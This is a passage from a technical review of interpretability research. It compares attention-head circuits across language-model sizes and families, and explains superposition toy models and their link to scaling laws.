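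Şahin and colleagues tested the link between induction heads and in-context learning by training a model with 1 billion parameters. They left out the loss at every position that an induction head could predict by copying, so training did little to reward copying. In an ordinary model trained for comparison, 12 of 128 heads scored high on the repeated-sequence test, but only one did in the altered model. The altered model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66 percent lower.

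Yet the altered model still learned tasks from examples. On 34 tasks that require producing an answer instead of copying one, it averaged 19.5 percent, against 20.6 percent for the ordinary model. When no example in the prompt had the same answer as the question, it scored higher than the ordinary model, 22.1 percent to 15.1 percent. Function-vector heads still developed and mattered. So strong induction heads do not seem necessary for function-vector heads to develop, at least at this size, even if many function-vector heads start as induction heads in ordinary training. However, the main comparison used one training run per method, and the altered model kept some weak induction-like heads.

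### Later tests and objections

Some experiments still find that induction heads matter in larger models. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, ablated a small share of these heads in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, and performance on abstract pattern tasks fell by up to about 32 percent. Yin and Steinhardt attribute results like this to heads that score high on both measures. That is plausible, because induction heads also seemed important in their own ablations until they excluded those heads, but their largest model had 7 billion parameters. The choice of task may also matter, because recognizing an abstract pattern in a prompt is closer to copying than naming a capital is.

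Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, repeated the test with exclusion on three new models of around 3 billion parameters. They trained one in the ordinary way, one that grew from four layers to 36 by duplicating some of its layers during training, and one that ran the same block of eight layers twice in each pass. In all three, function-vector heads mattered more than induction heads for few-shot performance and less for the token-loss difference, as Yin and Steinhardt had found.

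However, the grown and looped models relied on induction heads more than the ordinary one did, on both measures. In the grown model, ten of the twelve strongest induction heads were copies of two heads from the original four layers. The balance between the two mechanisms can therefore shift even when the final number of layers is the same, so a difference between two companies' models would not necessarily be due to scale.

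A small effect from ablating a whole group of heads is also ambiguous, because the heads may have opposing effects. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, found that among likely function-vector heads in three Pythia models, some supported the right answer and others suppressed it. In the model with 410 million parameters, on one task, ablating the supporters lowered the score for the right answer by 0.25 nats and ablating the suppressors raised it by 0.29. Ablating both groups caused almost no change. If the same is true of induction heads in large models, "no worse than random" could conceal two sizable effects that cancel. Wang's models were barely competent at these tasks, though, with 54.6 percent accuracy in this case, where guessing would give 50.

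Larger models may have ways to use context besides induction heads. According to *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), ablating every identified induction head reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance accuracy on artificial token sequences. A model with 3 billion parameters lost most of its accuracy but still did better than chance. It may have a second mechanism, or induction heads that the test missed.

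### The same parts with different strengths

The difference between the two kinds of head is less clear if "induction" includes matching on meaning. Olsson and colleagues suggested this broader definition because some heads in their 13-billion-parameter model copied random sequences and also matched lines of text by category. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, identified such a circuit. They gave models a dozen sentences labeled with arbitrary words such as "foo" and "bar", followed by a new sentence to label. Heads in the middle layers write each sentence's class, such as complaint or compliment, into the residual stream at its label. Heads in the upper layers then find labels whose recorded class matches the new sentence and copy them, as in the two-step induction circuit but with classes instead of tokens.

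Gao and Gao looked for this circuit in four of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They found the same kinds of parts at every size, but with different strengths. The difference showed when they swapped meaningful labels, so that sentences about animals were labeled "food" and vice versa. A model can then follow either the examples or the meaning of the words. Other researchers had found in 2023 that only large models follow the examples. Gao and Gao split each model's preference, measured in nats, into a term for following the examples and a term for following word meaning. With swapped labels the two terms oppose each other, so the net preference is the first minus the second.

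| Parameters | Part that follows the examples | Part that follows word meaning | Net preference for the examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 1.07 | 1.10 | −0.03 |
| 1.7 billion | 1.72 | 1.58 | +0.14 |
| 4 billion | 2.87 | 2.52 | +0.35 |
| 8 billion | 3.90 | 2.85 | +1.05 |

The smallest model shows almost no preference, while the largest clearly follows the examples. Both parts grow with model size, but the part that follows the examples grows faster. Larger models also have more heads that reduce the influence of word meaning. Unlike in the Clock and Pizza case, where different computations on each circle gave the same answers, here the answers change and the mechanism differs only in the balance between its parts.

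The circuit covers a narrow task, with two labels and at most twelve examples, and the right label always appears in the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt classify 32 of their 45 tasks as requiring the model to produce an answer instead of copying it, so the two results can both be correct. Size also does not determine whether the circuit forms. Gao and Gao found the label-reading heads in the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, but the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, from a different family, never developed them or learned the task.

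## Circuits compared across model sizes

In the Qwen3 models, one circuit had the same parts at every size, and only the strengths of those parts changed. The strongest evidence that circuits recur in this way comes from Tigges and colleagues, who searched for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

### One procedure, different heads

They chose four tasks that small models can do. One is the John and Mary task, which researchers call *indirect object identification* because the answer, "Mary", is the indirect object of "gave". In the others, a model has to continue "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" with "he", "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a two-digit number above 32, and "The keys on the cabinet" with "are".

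To search many checkpoints of several models, Tigges and colleagues used a fast approximation called *edge attribution patching with integrated gradients* (EAP-IG). It uses gradients, the slopes also used in training, to estimate how much the loss would change if one connection carried activations from the altered sentence, in which Mary does the giving. It needs the same number of passes through the model no matter how many connections there are. The researchers then kept just enough of the highest-scoring connections to preserve 80 percent of the model's performance. A different mechanism could supply the rest, which is up to a fifth of the performance.

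They tracked the procedure itself only for the John and Mary task. In the model with 160 million parameters, induction heads detect that "John" has appeared before. "S-inhibition" heads (S for subject) pass this information to the name movers, which use it to find "Mary". The copy-suppression heads act separately on "John".

To check whether other checkpoints and sizes used the same steps, they disabled the heads responsible for each step and divided the effect by that of disabling every component that could have influenced the same point. If disabling all of them lowered Mary's lead by 2 points, and disabling only the S-inhibition heads lowered it by 1.4, that step would score 70 percent. In models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, scores were generally above 50 percent, and above 70 percent for name movers and copy-suppression heads. The model with 70 million parameters never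 learned the task.

The heads that carried out these steps kept changing during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and performance held steady. Larger models also had larger circuits, with a correlation of 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task, though over only a handful of models. A larger circuit could have more heads sharing the same steps or an additional route to the answer, and counting components cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

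These results support the view that models of different sizes use the same procedure, if it is described fairly loosely. With a score just above 50 percent, other influences could still matter a good deal. One clear difference is that the larger models detect the repeated name partly with "duplicate-token" heads, which attend to an earlier copy of the same word, while the circuit in the 160-million-parameter model has none. Disabling such heads should therefore hurt the larger models on this task but not the smaller one.

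Individual types of attention head recur over an even wider range of sizes. *Successor Heads* (2023) describes heads that advance a sequence by one step, such as from "Monday" to "Tuesday", in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 models with 31 million to at least 12 billion parameters. A recurring type of head is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than a recurring circuit, because models can use the same type of head differently. For example, copy-suppression heads hurt performance in the GPT-2 model where researchers first mapped the John and Mary circuit, because they lowered the right name's score, but they help in Pythia, where they lower the wrong name's score.

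### How much models of the same size differ

The duplicate-token heads could be missing because of model size or by chance, because of the random starting weights. To tell which, researchers need to measure how much models of the same size differ when only the *random seed*, the number that determines the starting weights, changes.

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained 26 designs of small language model, with 7 million to 124 million parameters. They trained each design with 2, 4 or 8 layers 50 times, and each design with 12 layers five times. For every head $h$ in one copy of a model, they looked for the head in the same layer of each other copy that had the most similar attention pattern on a set of prompts. The head's stability is the average of these best matches:

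$$S(h) = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n} \max_{h'}\ \mathrm{sim}(h, h'_n)$$

Here $N$ is the number of copies, $n$ runs over the other copies, and $h'_n$ is a head in the same layer of copy $n$. The similarity is 1 for identical patterns. If a head's best matches in three other copies have similarities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, its stability is 0.7.

In an eight-layer model, the average stability of heads fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth. Heads in the middle layers were the least stable, and the gap between the most and least stable layers widened as models got deeper. Weight decay, which penalizes large parameters, made the heads of deeper models much more stable and hardly affected performance. The residual stream differed far less between copies of a model than the heads did, which suggests that the copies divided similar work among their heads in different ways.

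Similar attention patterns do not guarantee similar functions. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* reports that in three models of about 1 billion parameters, 43 to 78 percent of heads attend mainly to the first token of a text. Two such heads would have almost identical attention patterns even if they copied different information, so similarity scores based on these patterns probably overstate how alike the heads' functions are.

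Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes several ways in which components of two models can correspond: they can have the same function, appear at the same point in training, sit at a similar depth, connect to similar components, or occupy a similar region in the space of possible weights. He argues that only the same function is strictly necessary for saying that the components do the same thing, but that each further match makes the claim more convincing. In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, he explains that attention heads, like neurons, are numbered arbitrarily, so sharing a number is not evidence that two heads correspond.

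Previous-token heads, the simple heads that supply induction heads with information, formed at about the same point in training across model sizes, but their depth was less regular. The Pythia project provides nine versions of each of its models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, each trained from a different seed. In nearly all of them, strong attention to the preceding token appeared around training step 1,000, after roughly 2 billion tokens. Among the 14-million-parameter models, the heads tended to form in layer 3 in some versions and in layer 4 in others.

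Trott then asked which properties of two models predict that their heads will develop alike. He recorded the strongest previous-token attention in each model over training and correlated the resulting curves for every pair of models. The average correlation was 0.99 between models of the same size and 0.95 between models of different sizes. Sharing a design raised the expected correlation by about 0.05, and a tenfold increase in the size of either model raised it by about 0.03. Larger models also developed these heads slightly earlier, faster and more strongly.

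The correlations are less impressive than they look, because any two curves that start low and rise around the same step will correlate highly. Trott also measured only where the heads attend, without ablating them. Still, his result and that of Bali and colleagues set a useful standard for comparing sizes. Retraining the same model can change which heads it uses or move them to slightly different layers, so such differences between a small and a large model need not come from size. A difference in the type of head, or in the steps of the procedure, is more interesting, but attributing it to size requires several seeds at each size. The largest models trained with several seeds have 410 million parameters in Trott's work and 124 million in that of Bali and colleagues, well below the sizes in most of the 2026 comparisons.

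### The same task in other families

Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, asked six models questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:". Each model answered at least 98 percent correctly. The researchers then swapped the two numbers, which reverses the answer, and patched one head at a time with its activation from the original question. A head scores 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if it fully restores the original answer.

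| Model | Parameters | Highest-scoring head | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 1.7 billion | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3 | 4 billion | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

In the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the two highest-scoring heads were both in layer 24. The main directions of variation in the residual stream separated questions with the answer "yes" from those with the answer "no" after that layer, but not before it. Adding a multiple of either head's main output direction shifted the model's preference between the two answers and often reversed it. A head in layer 20 supplied information to both heads.

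The other three Qwen models had one or two key heads with the same role, even though Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 are different generations. The key heads were in layer 17 of 28, layer 24 of 36, layer 22 of 36 and layer 18 of 28, all 60 to 67 percent of the way through the network. One would hope to see this match in relative depth if a small model were a good guide to a larger one.

In the Llama model, the residual stream already separated the two kinds of question at layer 13, two layers before the highest-scoring head. In the Gemma model, partial separation began around layer 18, seven layers before the highest-scoring head. Bhardia and colleagues conclude that many components compute the signal together, and that the heads they located in these two models mostly pass it on.

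The difference in timing is better supported than the difference in concentration. Gemma's scores are nearly flat, but Llama's top head stands out from the others more than the top head in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model does. The timing is also uncertain, because the researchers looked for separation only along the two directions in which the activations varied most. A weaker signal in another direction could have been present earlier in the Qwen models too. Size probably does not explain the difference, because the largest Qwen model is nearly as big as the Llama model. Instruction tuning is a possible cause, since Bhardia and colleagues list only the Llama and Gemma models as instruction-tuned.

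In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Yongzhong Xu instead kept size roughly constant by comparing three models that each use about 1 billion parameters at a time: a Pythia model, an OLMo model and OLMoE, the mixture-of-experts model in which Li and colleagues looked for grokking. He selected heads by where they attend, ablated a group of them, and compared the damage with that from ablating random heads in the same layers.

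On the John and Mary task, each model depended most on a different type of head. Ablating previous-token heads lowered Pythia's accuracy from 90 percent to 8 percent but raised OLMo's by 6 percentage points. Ablating S-inhibition heads lowered OLMo's accuracy by 32 points, and ablating name movers lowered OLMoE's by 18. Xu repeated the comparison on three more tasks, and of the 12 combinations of task and model, no two had the same main cause with an effect of similar size. But some combinations shared a main cause and differed only in the size of the effect, since OLMoE relied mainly on previous-token heads in three of its four tasks.

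Xu's results for Pythia also conflict in part with the procedure that Tigges and colleagues described for the same family. Ablating the five heads that looked most like name movers made the Pythia model 7 points more accurate, but when Xu ablated them together with the S-inhibition heads, accuracy fell to 38 percent and the model began to prefer "John". The model may therefore have an early route to the answer and a late one that uses the name movers. The conflict could also come from the methods, since Tigges and colleagues required a head to affect the answer, whereas Xu selected heads only by their attention patterns. Even a single search method, EAP-IG, returns noticeably different circuits for different samples of the same task, according to *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026). Bayat Makou and colleagues found that such variants are often interchangeable.

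### What the design of attention changes

Model families differ in how their attention heads share parts. For each position, a head computes a *query*, and for each earlier position a *key* and a *value*. The better the query matches a key, the more weight the head gives to that position's value, which is the information it copies. Pythia uses standard multi-head attention, in which every head has its own queries, keys and values. Qwen2.5 uses *grouped-query attention*, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values, which saves memory when the model runs. The smallest Qwen2.5 model has 14 query heads in each layer but only two sets of keys and values.

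In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Sohan Venkatesh compared three Pythia models with three Qwen2.5 models. He ranked the heads by importance and ablated them one by one until 80 percent of the performance on a task was gone. The tasks were the John and Mary task, completing repeated random sequences, and recalling facts such as "The capital of France is Paris". If a few ablations are enough, the task depends on few heads.

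| Model | Attention design | John and Mary | Repeated sequences | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160 million | standard | 5 | more than 20 | 135 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | standard | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | standard | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | grouped | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | grouped | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | grouped | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The table uses facts that all three models in a family knew. With a different set of facts for each model, the largest Pythia model needed four ablations instead of 93. The Qwen models needed one ablation with either set.

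Venkatesh concludes from these numbers that attention design matters more than size, but part of the contrast comes from the unit he counted. Disabling one shared set of keys and values in a Qwen model disables every query head that uses it, and in the 1.5-billion-parameter model six heads share each set. Six ablations could therefore affect as many as 36 query heads, compared with 22 in the Pythia model of similar size. The contrast on factual recall is far too large for the counting unit to explain, but the two families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe. Venkatesh acknowledges that isolating the effect of attention design would require matched models trained with and without grouping.

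The comparison within the Qwen2.5 family tests the effect of size more directly. Ablating attention in layer 0, the first layer, reduced factual recall by 36 percent in the 0.5-billion-parameter model, 97 percent in the 1.5-billion model and 93 percent in the 7-billion model. On the John and Mary task, the most important heads were in the last layer of the smallest model and in layer 0 of the other two. Venkatesh calls this a discrete *phase transition* between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters.

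If he is right, he has found a mechanistic discontinuity across sizes of real language models, which is rarer than one during training. But three sizes, apparently with one training run each, are weak evidence for a sharp threshold. The smallest model could differ because of its starting weights, or the change could be gradual between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, where he tested no models. He also reports the number of ablations needed to break the smallest model's factual recall inconsistently, as eight in the text and one in the results table. It is also unclear whether the layer-0 figures come from disabling one shared set of keys and values or every head in the layer.

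A more basic problem is that layer 0 may do something every task needs. The first layers turn raw tokens into a form that later layers can use, so damage there could ruin factual recall without touching any mechanism specific to facts. Venkatesh's controls, such as a random head from the middle of the network, do not rule this out, because middle heads may be less essential. Xu's experiments show how serious the problem can be. On a task of continuing sequences such as the days of the week, ablating the heads he had selected in OLMo, mostly from the first layers, lowered performance by 81 percentage points, while ablating random heads from the same layers lowered it by 58 points on average.

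A fairer test would compare the key heads in layer 0 with other heads in that layer, and measure how the ablation affects the model's predictions on ordinary text. If the model can no longer predict any text, the result is weak evidence about how it recalls facts. The sizes would still differ, since the smallest model lost much less, but the difference would be in how fragile the first layer is.

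### Shared circuits for several languages

Anthropic has compared two of its own models in a different way. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. They trained a *replacement model* that approximates the original with more interpretable units, each representing a feature, and traced how these features influence one another. The method gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they present are ones where it worked.

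Researchers asked Haiku to complete a sentence about the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found very similar circuits. Features for smallness and for opposites, which respond in all three languages, activated a feature for largeness, while separate features tracked the language of the prompt and selected the right word. To test this, the researchers replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt, and the model gave a synonym in each language. Replacing the features for "small" with features for "hot" produced the word for "cold" in each language, and replacing the language features changed the language of the answer.

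They then estimated how general this sharing is. For a paragraph and its translation, they measured overlap as the number of features active in both divided by the number active in at least one, with unrelated paragraphs as a baseline. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers and was higher in Haiku than in a smaller model, especially for languages with different scripts. Anthropic says that Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as the smaller model does.

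This is evidence that size can change how a model organizes an ability it already has. A smaller model seems to handle each language more separately, while a larger one seems to rely more on shared machinery. Kumar and colleagues raised the possibility that GPT-4 had similarly merged the separate counting procedures that GPT-3 appeared to have. The difference could affect training, since a model trained in English to stop giving some bad advice is more likely to stop giving it in French if both languages use the same features.

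Anthropic does not name the smaller model or give the size of either, and a comparison of two models is not enough to tell whether the change is gradual or sudden. The comparison measured shared features, while the experiments that replaced parts of a circuit were done only on Haiku. Each model also needs its own replacement model, and if one replacement is more accurate than the other, that could account for some of the gap. In Haiku, English behaves as the default output, and other languages need more help from language-specific features.

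### From these models to frontier models

Apart from Haiku, the largest model in these comparisons has 9 billion parameters. Circuit researchers have occasionally studied larger models. In 2023, Tom Lieberum and colleagues studied how Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model, answers multiple-choice questions. According to *Architecture, Not Scale*, the standard methods worked at that size, but the researchers only partly understood the components they found. They also studied only one model, so their work could not show whether a smaller related model used the same circuit.

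The best evidence that circuits recur across model sizes comes from the Pythia family, which uses standard attention, whereas most deployed frontier models use grouped-query attention or something like it. If attention design shapes circuits as much as Venkatesh believes, the regularities in Pythia may not hold for those models. The Qwen models are closer to current practice, and their results are mixed. Their circuits for comparing numbers are consistent from 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, but their circuits for recalling facts appear to reorganize between 0.5 and 1.5 billion.

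Comparing circuits across sizes requires tasks that the small models can do, so these studies also leave out everything only large models can do. Their tasks have answers of a single word or number and were not chosen for their relevance to safety. Venkatesh, for example, leaves open whether his findings extend to circuits for deception. Tigges and colleagues consider it very possible that harder tasks, which allow a wider range of algorithms, would show different trends.

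## Superposition: how networks pack features, and whether this changes with size

Attention heads read features from the residual stream and write others back into it. Even if the heads follow the same procedure in small and large networks, size could change how a network stores those features. A layer has a fixed number of *dimensions*, the entries in its list of activations, and language seems to need far more features than that. A vocabulary alone can exceed 50,000 tokens, while the residual stream usually has at most a few thousand entries per position. In *superposition*, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, which causes interference between them. If small and large networks packed features differently, the loss could fall smoothly as networks grew while the tools for reading features stopped working.

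### A toy model of packing

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built small networks whose features they chose themselves. The input $x$ is a list of $n$ features. Each one is zero with a certain probability, called its *sparsity*, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the list into $m$ numbers, fewer than $n$, and then rebuild it:

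$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^T h + b)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W$ is the direction in which the network stores one feature, and $W^T$ reads the feature back along the same direction. The constants in $b$ can cancel small errors. The loss is the squared difference between $x$ and $x'$, with each feature's error multiplied by its *importance*, a number for how much the feature matters to the task.

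Features stored in perpendicular directions do not interfere with each other, but $m$ dimensions have room for only $m$ perpendicular directions. Any further feature must overlap with others, so reading one also picks up part of those it overlaps with. Without ReLU, this interference always outweighs the benefit of storing extra features, so the best network keeps the $m$ most important features and drops the others. With ReLU, the result depends on sparsity, or how rarely the features are present. A network with 20 features and 5 dimensions still kept only the top five when every feature was always present. When the features were rarer, it stored more of them, and the less important ones were the first to overlap.

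### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case has two features and a single number $h$ to hold them. The network can store only the first feature ($W = [1, 0]$), only the second ($W = [0, 1]$), or both in opposite directions ($W = [1, -1]$). In the last case, $h = x_1 - x_2$, so a positive $h$ stands for the first feature and a negative $h$ for the second.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), compares dropping a feature with letting two features share a dimension, when each feature is either present (1) or absent (0) and is present with probability $p$. Dropping a feature causes an error of 1 whenever that feature is present, so the expected loss is $p$. Sharing the dimension causes no error when only one feature is present, because ReLU removes the negative reading. If both are present, they cancel, $h$ is 0, and the network misses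 both. This happens with probability $p^2$ and causes an error of 2, so the expected loss is $2p^2$. Sharing is better whenever $p$ is below one half. At $p = 0.01$, the expected loss is 0.01 for dropping a feature and 0.0002 for sharing. Sparsity favors sharing because errors occur only when both features are present, which is very unlikely when each is rare.

The same calculation works if the features differ in importance. Suppose the first has importance 1 and the second has importance $I$.

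| Solution | $W$ | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the second feature | $[1, 0]$ | $Ip$ |
| Drop the first feature | $[0, 1]$ | $p$ |
| Store both in opposite directions | $[1, -1]$ | $(1 + I)p^2$ |

With $I = 0.5$, sharing becomes the best solution when $p$ falls below one third. At $p = 0.34$, the loss is 0.170 if the network drops the second feature and 0.173 if the two features share. At $p = 0.33$, the losses are 0.165 and 0.163. The best weight for the second feature therefore jumps from 0 to −1, while the lowest achievable loss only changes from 0.170 to 0.163. That loss is continuous in $p$, but its slope changes at the crossing point. Varying the importance also makes the best solution switch abruptly. If $p$ stays at 0.25, the best network drops the second feature when $I$ is below 1/3, drops the first when $I$ is above 3, and stores both in between.

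Elhage and colleagues tested this by training ten networks at each of many combinations of sparsity and importance. The networks fell into the same three regions. The boundaries were mostly sharp, but the change was more gradual near the point where the three regions meet. Letting a network output a dropped feature's average value instead of zero also moves the boundaries but doesn't remove them.

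Dropping and sharing are different mechanisms under the working criterion because a new input can distinguish them. When both features are present, the first network in the table outputs the first feature correctly, while the sharing network outputs nothing. Ordinary data would seldom reveal this difference if the features are rare.

Sparsity and importance depend on the data, though, not on the size of the network. When Elhage and colleagues trained larger networks on 400 equally important features, the features formed regular shapes such as opposite pairs, triangles and pentagons, and sparsity determined which shapes appeared. Doubling the number of dimensions doubled the number of features stored, as long as there were many more features than dimensions. In this setting, a larger network stores more features in the same way. They did see sudden jumps, but during training, when single features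 took up a different fraction of a dimension and the loss dropped at the same moment. They suspected that smooth loss curves in large models consist of many such jumps.

### Weak and strong superposition

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) used nearly the same toy model to study how the loss depends on width, the number of dimensions $m$. Their features vary in frequency instead of importance. In what they call *weak superposition*, the network stores only the most frequent features, ideally about one per dimension, with little interference, and drops the rest. In *strong superposition*, it stores every feature, and the features' directions overlap.

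They used weight decay to move networks between the regimes. Weight decay slightly shrinks every feature's direction at each training step. Frequent features produce enough corrections to restore their directions, but rare features do not, so their directions shrink to nothing. When Liu and colleagues ran weight decay in reverse, pushing every direction toward a length of 1, even the rare features survived. The fraction of features stored changed smoothly between the two extremes.

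In the weak regime, the loss comes from the features that are missing. If $p_i$ is the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature and the network stores the top $m$, then

$$L \approx \frac{4}{3}\sum_{i>m} p_i,$$

where 4/3 is the average squared strength of a feature when it is present. If the frequencies follow a power law, $p_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha$ above 1, the loss is proportional to $m^{-(\alpha-1)}$. This is the sum from the quantization model with features in place of skills. With $\alpha = 1.2$, doubling the width lowers the loss by only 13 percent. If the frequencies follow some other pattern, the loss is not a power law at all.

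In the strong regime nothing is missing, and the loss comes from interference. Geometry limits how small the interference can be. Among $\nu$ directions of length 1 in $m$ dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by

$$\sqrt{\frac{\nu - m}{m(\nu - 1)}},$$

which is close to $1/\sqrt{m}$ if there are many more directions than dimensions. For 100,000 features in 1,000 dimensions this is about 0.031, and in 2,000 dimensions about 0.022. The error depends on the square of the overlap, so doubling the width halves it, and the loss is proportional to $1/m$.

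Liu and colleagues fitted exponents of 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89 for three very different frequency patterns. The law changed only when a few features were far more common than the rest. For power-law frequencies with $\alpha$ above about 1.5, the exponent rose to roughly $2(\alpha - 1)$, a rule they observed but did not derive. At the same width, networks with strong superposition also had lower loss than networks with weak superposition.

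### Measurements on language models

To test real models, Liu and colleagues treated each token as a feature and examined the matrix that converts the residual stream into logits. Each token has one row in this matrix, which is the direction that raises its logit. They studied four model families (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. Every token had a row of substantial length although there were far more tokens than dimensions, so they placed all the models in the strong regime. The average squared overlap between rows fell roughly as $1/m$, with considerable noise.

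They then measured the models' losses on four collections of text and fitted

$$L = \frac{C}{m^{\alpha_m}} + L_0,$$

with one $C$ and one exponent for all the models but a separate constant $L_0$ for each combination of family and text. The exponent came out at 0.91 ± 0.04. For Chinchilla, a set of models that DeepMind trained to study scaling, they inferred 0.88 ± 0.06 from published results. The frequencies of tokens follow a power law with $\alpha$ close to 1, for which the weak regime predicts that extra width would hardly lower the loss. The measured exponents are much closer to the strong regime's prediction of 1.

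If the models are in the strong regime throughout, growth from 100 million to 70 billion parameters changes how crowded the features are but not the kind of packing. A switch between regimes remains possible in theory, but it would not occur in this range. That would strengthen the case for using small models as guides to large ones, since a small model would hold the same kind of representation with more noise. Elhage and colleagues had similarly suggested that a network with superposition can be thought of as a noisy simulation of a much larger network with the same features and no interference.

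The evidence that all these models are in the strong regime is weaker than the exponents suggest. A language model has to be able to produce any token in its vocabulary, so its output matrix almost has to contain a usable row for every token. Finding those rows shows little about whether the model drops rare features in its middle layers, where it has to discover features that no vocabulary lists. Shi and colleagues similarly object that measurements of the output matrix do not identify what makes the loss fall in the rest of the network.

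The exponent also depends on the constants in the fit. Michaud and colleagues' exponent of 0.083 for the Pythia models relates loss to the number of parameters, which grows roughly as the 2.5th power of width, so the exponent for width is about 0.2. Liu and colleagues most likely get a different exponent because they subtract a floor from the loss before measuring how fast the rest falls. Subtracting some floor is certainly right, but they estimate its height in the same fit as the exponent.

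Another difficulty is that wider models are usually deeper too. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, a position paper by two of the same researchers, separate the effects:

$$L = L_0 + \frac{a}{m} + \frac{b}{\ell} + c\,\tau^{-1/3}$$

Here $a$, $b$ and $c$ are fitted constants and $L_0$ is again a floor. The second term falls with width because of superposition. The third falls with depth $\ell$ because many layers make similar corrections and their errors average out, and the last falls with training time $\tau$. The formula fits the Pythia models, but the width and depth terms for Pythia were fitted to six models with three unknowns, and Liu and Gore concede that the range of sizes is too narrow to be conclusive. The Chinchilla models vary more in size and also fit the formula. The Farseer models support the overall dependence on model size, but their width is exactly proportional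 to their depth, so the effects of the two cannot be separated.

Liu and Gore also discuss the rival explanation that the loss follows a power law because the data do, as in the quantization model, and that the exponents should therefore vary with the data. They propose that both accounts may be right at different stages, with the data's statistics determining how fast the loss falls early in training and generic mechanisms determining it later. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) extends the superposition account to how the loss falls over training. In its simplified model, mixing features together makes the network learn them collectively instead of each at its own speed.

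The formula's prediction for depth fits the evidence less well. If the width and depth terms both have this form, a model's best depth should grow as the cube root of its parameter count. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) varied depth and width at fixed parameter counts and found an exponent of 0.46 instead of 1/3, though only for one training recipe.

Liu and colleagues tested no models above 70 billion parameters, so their measurements don't cover the largest ones. They note that developers seem to scale from 70 billion to 700 billion mainly by adding layers, and they expect limits on processing, rather than storage, to matter more at that scale.

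### Width can decide what a network stores

Liu and colleagues produced their regimes by changing weight decay. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, showed that changing width alone can produce a related change. They used the toy model with 10,000 equally frequent features, of which about 50 were present at a time. Narrow networks stored some features well and gave the others almost no space, even though nothing distinguished the features. As width grew, the fraction of features stored rose to 100 percent.

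The cause is a competition between two costs. Dropping a feature costs the same at any width, while storing it adds interference, which shrinks as the width grows. The balance tips at a critical width of about

$$m^* \sim E \ln\frac{n}{E},$$

where $E$ is the average number of features present at once, and the formula leaves out a constant factor. For 10,000 features with 50 present, it gives 265. Below this width the loss falls slowly as networks widen, and above it as $1/m$. If some features are rarer than others, the network stores the rare ones last and the critical width is larger.

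This qualifies the conclusion that growth affects only crowding. A language model below its critical width lacks some features that a wider one has. But the change is continuous, and superposition occurs both above and below the critical width, because even the narrow networks stored more features than they had dimensions. The network as a whole therefore has no mechanistic discontinuity, though the change comes closer to one for a single feature, which had either substantial space or practically none in the narrow networks. Someone monitoring a rare feature might find it in a large model but not in a small one.

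Where real models stand relative to the critical width is uncertain. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, tried to place the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, which has 1,024 dimensions. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a helper network that learns a large dictionary of directions and describes each activation as a sum of a few of them. In a middle layer it found 28,665 features, with about 218 active at a time. Their formula is equivalent to that of Guo and colleagues without the missing constant:

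$$218.3 \times \ln\frac{28{,}665}{218.3} \approx 1{,}065$$

This is just above the model's actual width, which would put the model almost exactly at the boundary. That result is somewhat suspect because the dictionary had room for only 32,768 directions, so it could not have found many more features than it did, and a larger dictionary might have. The missing constant could also move the boundary in either direction.

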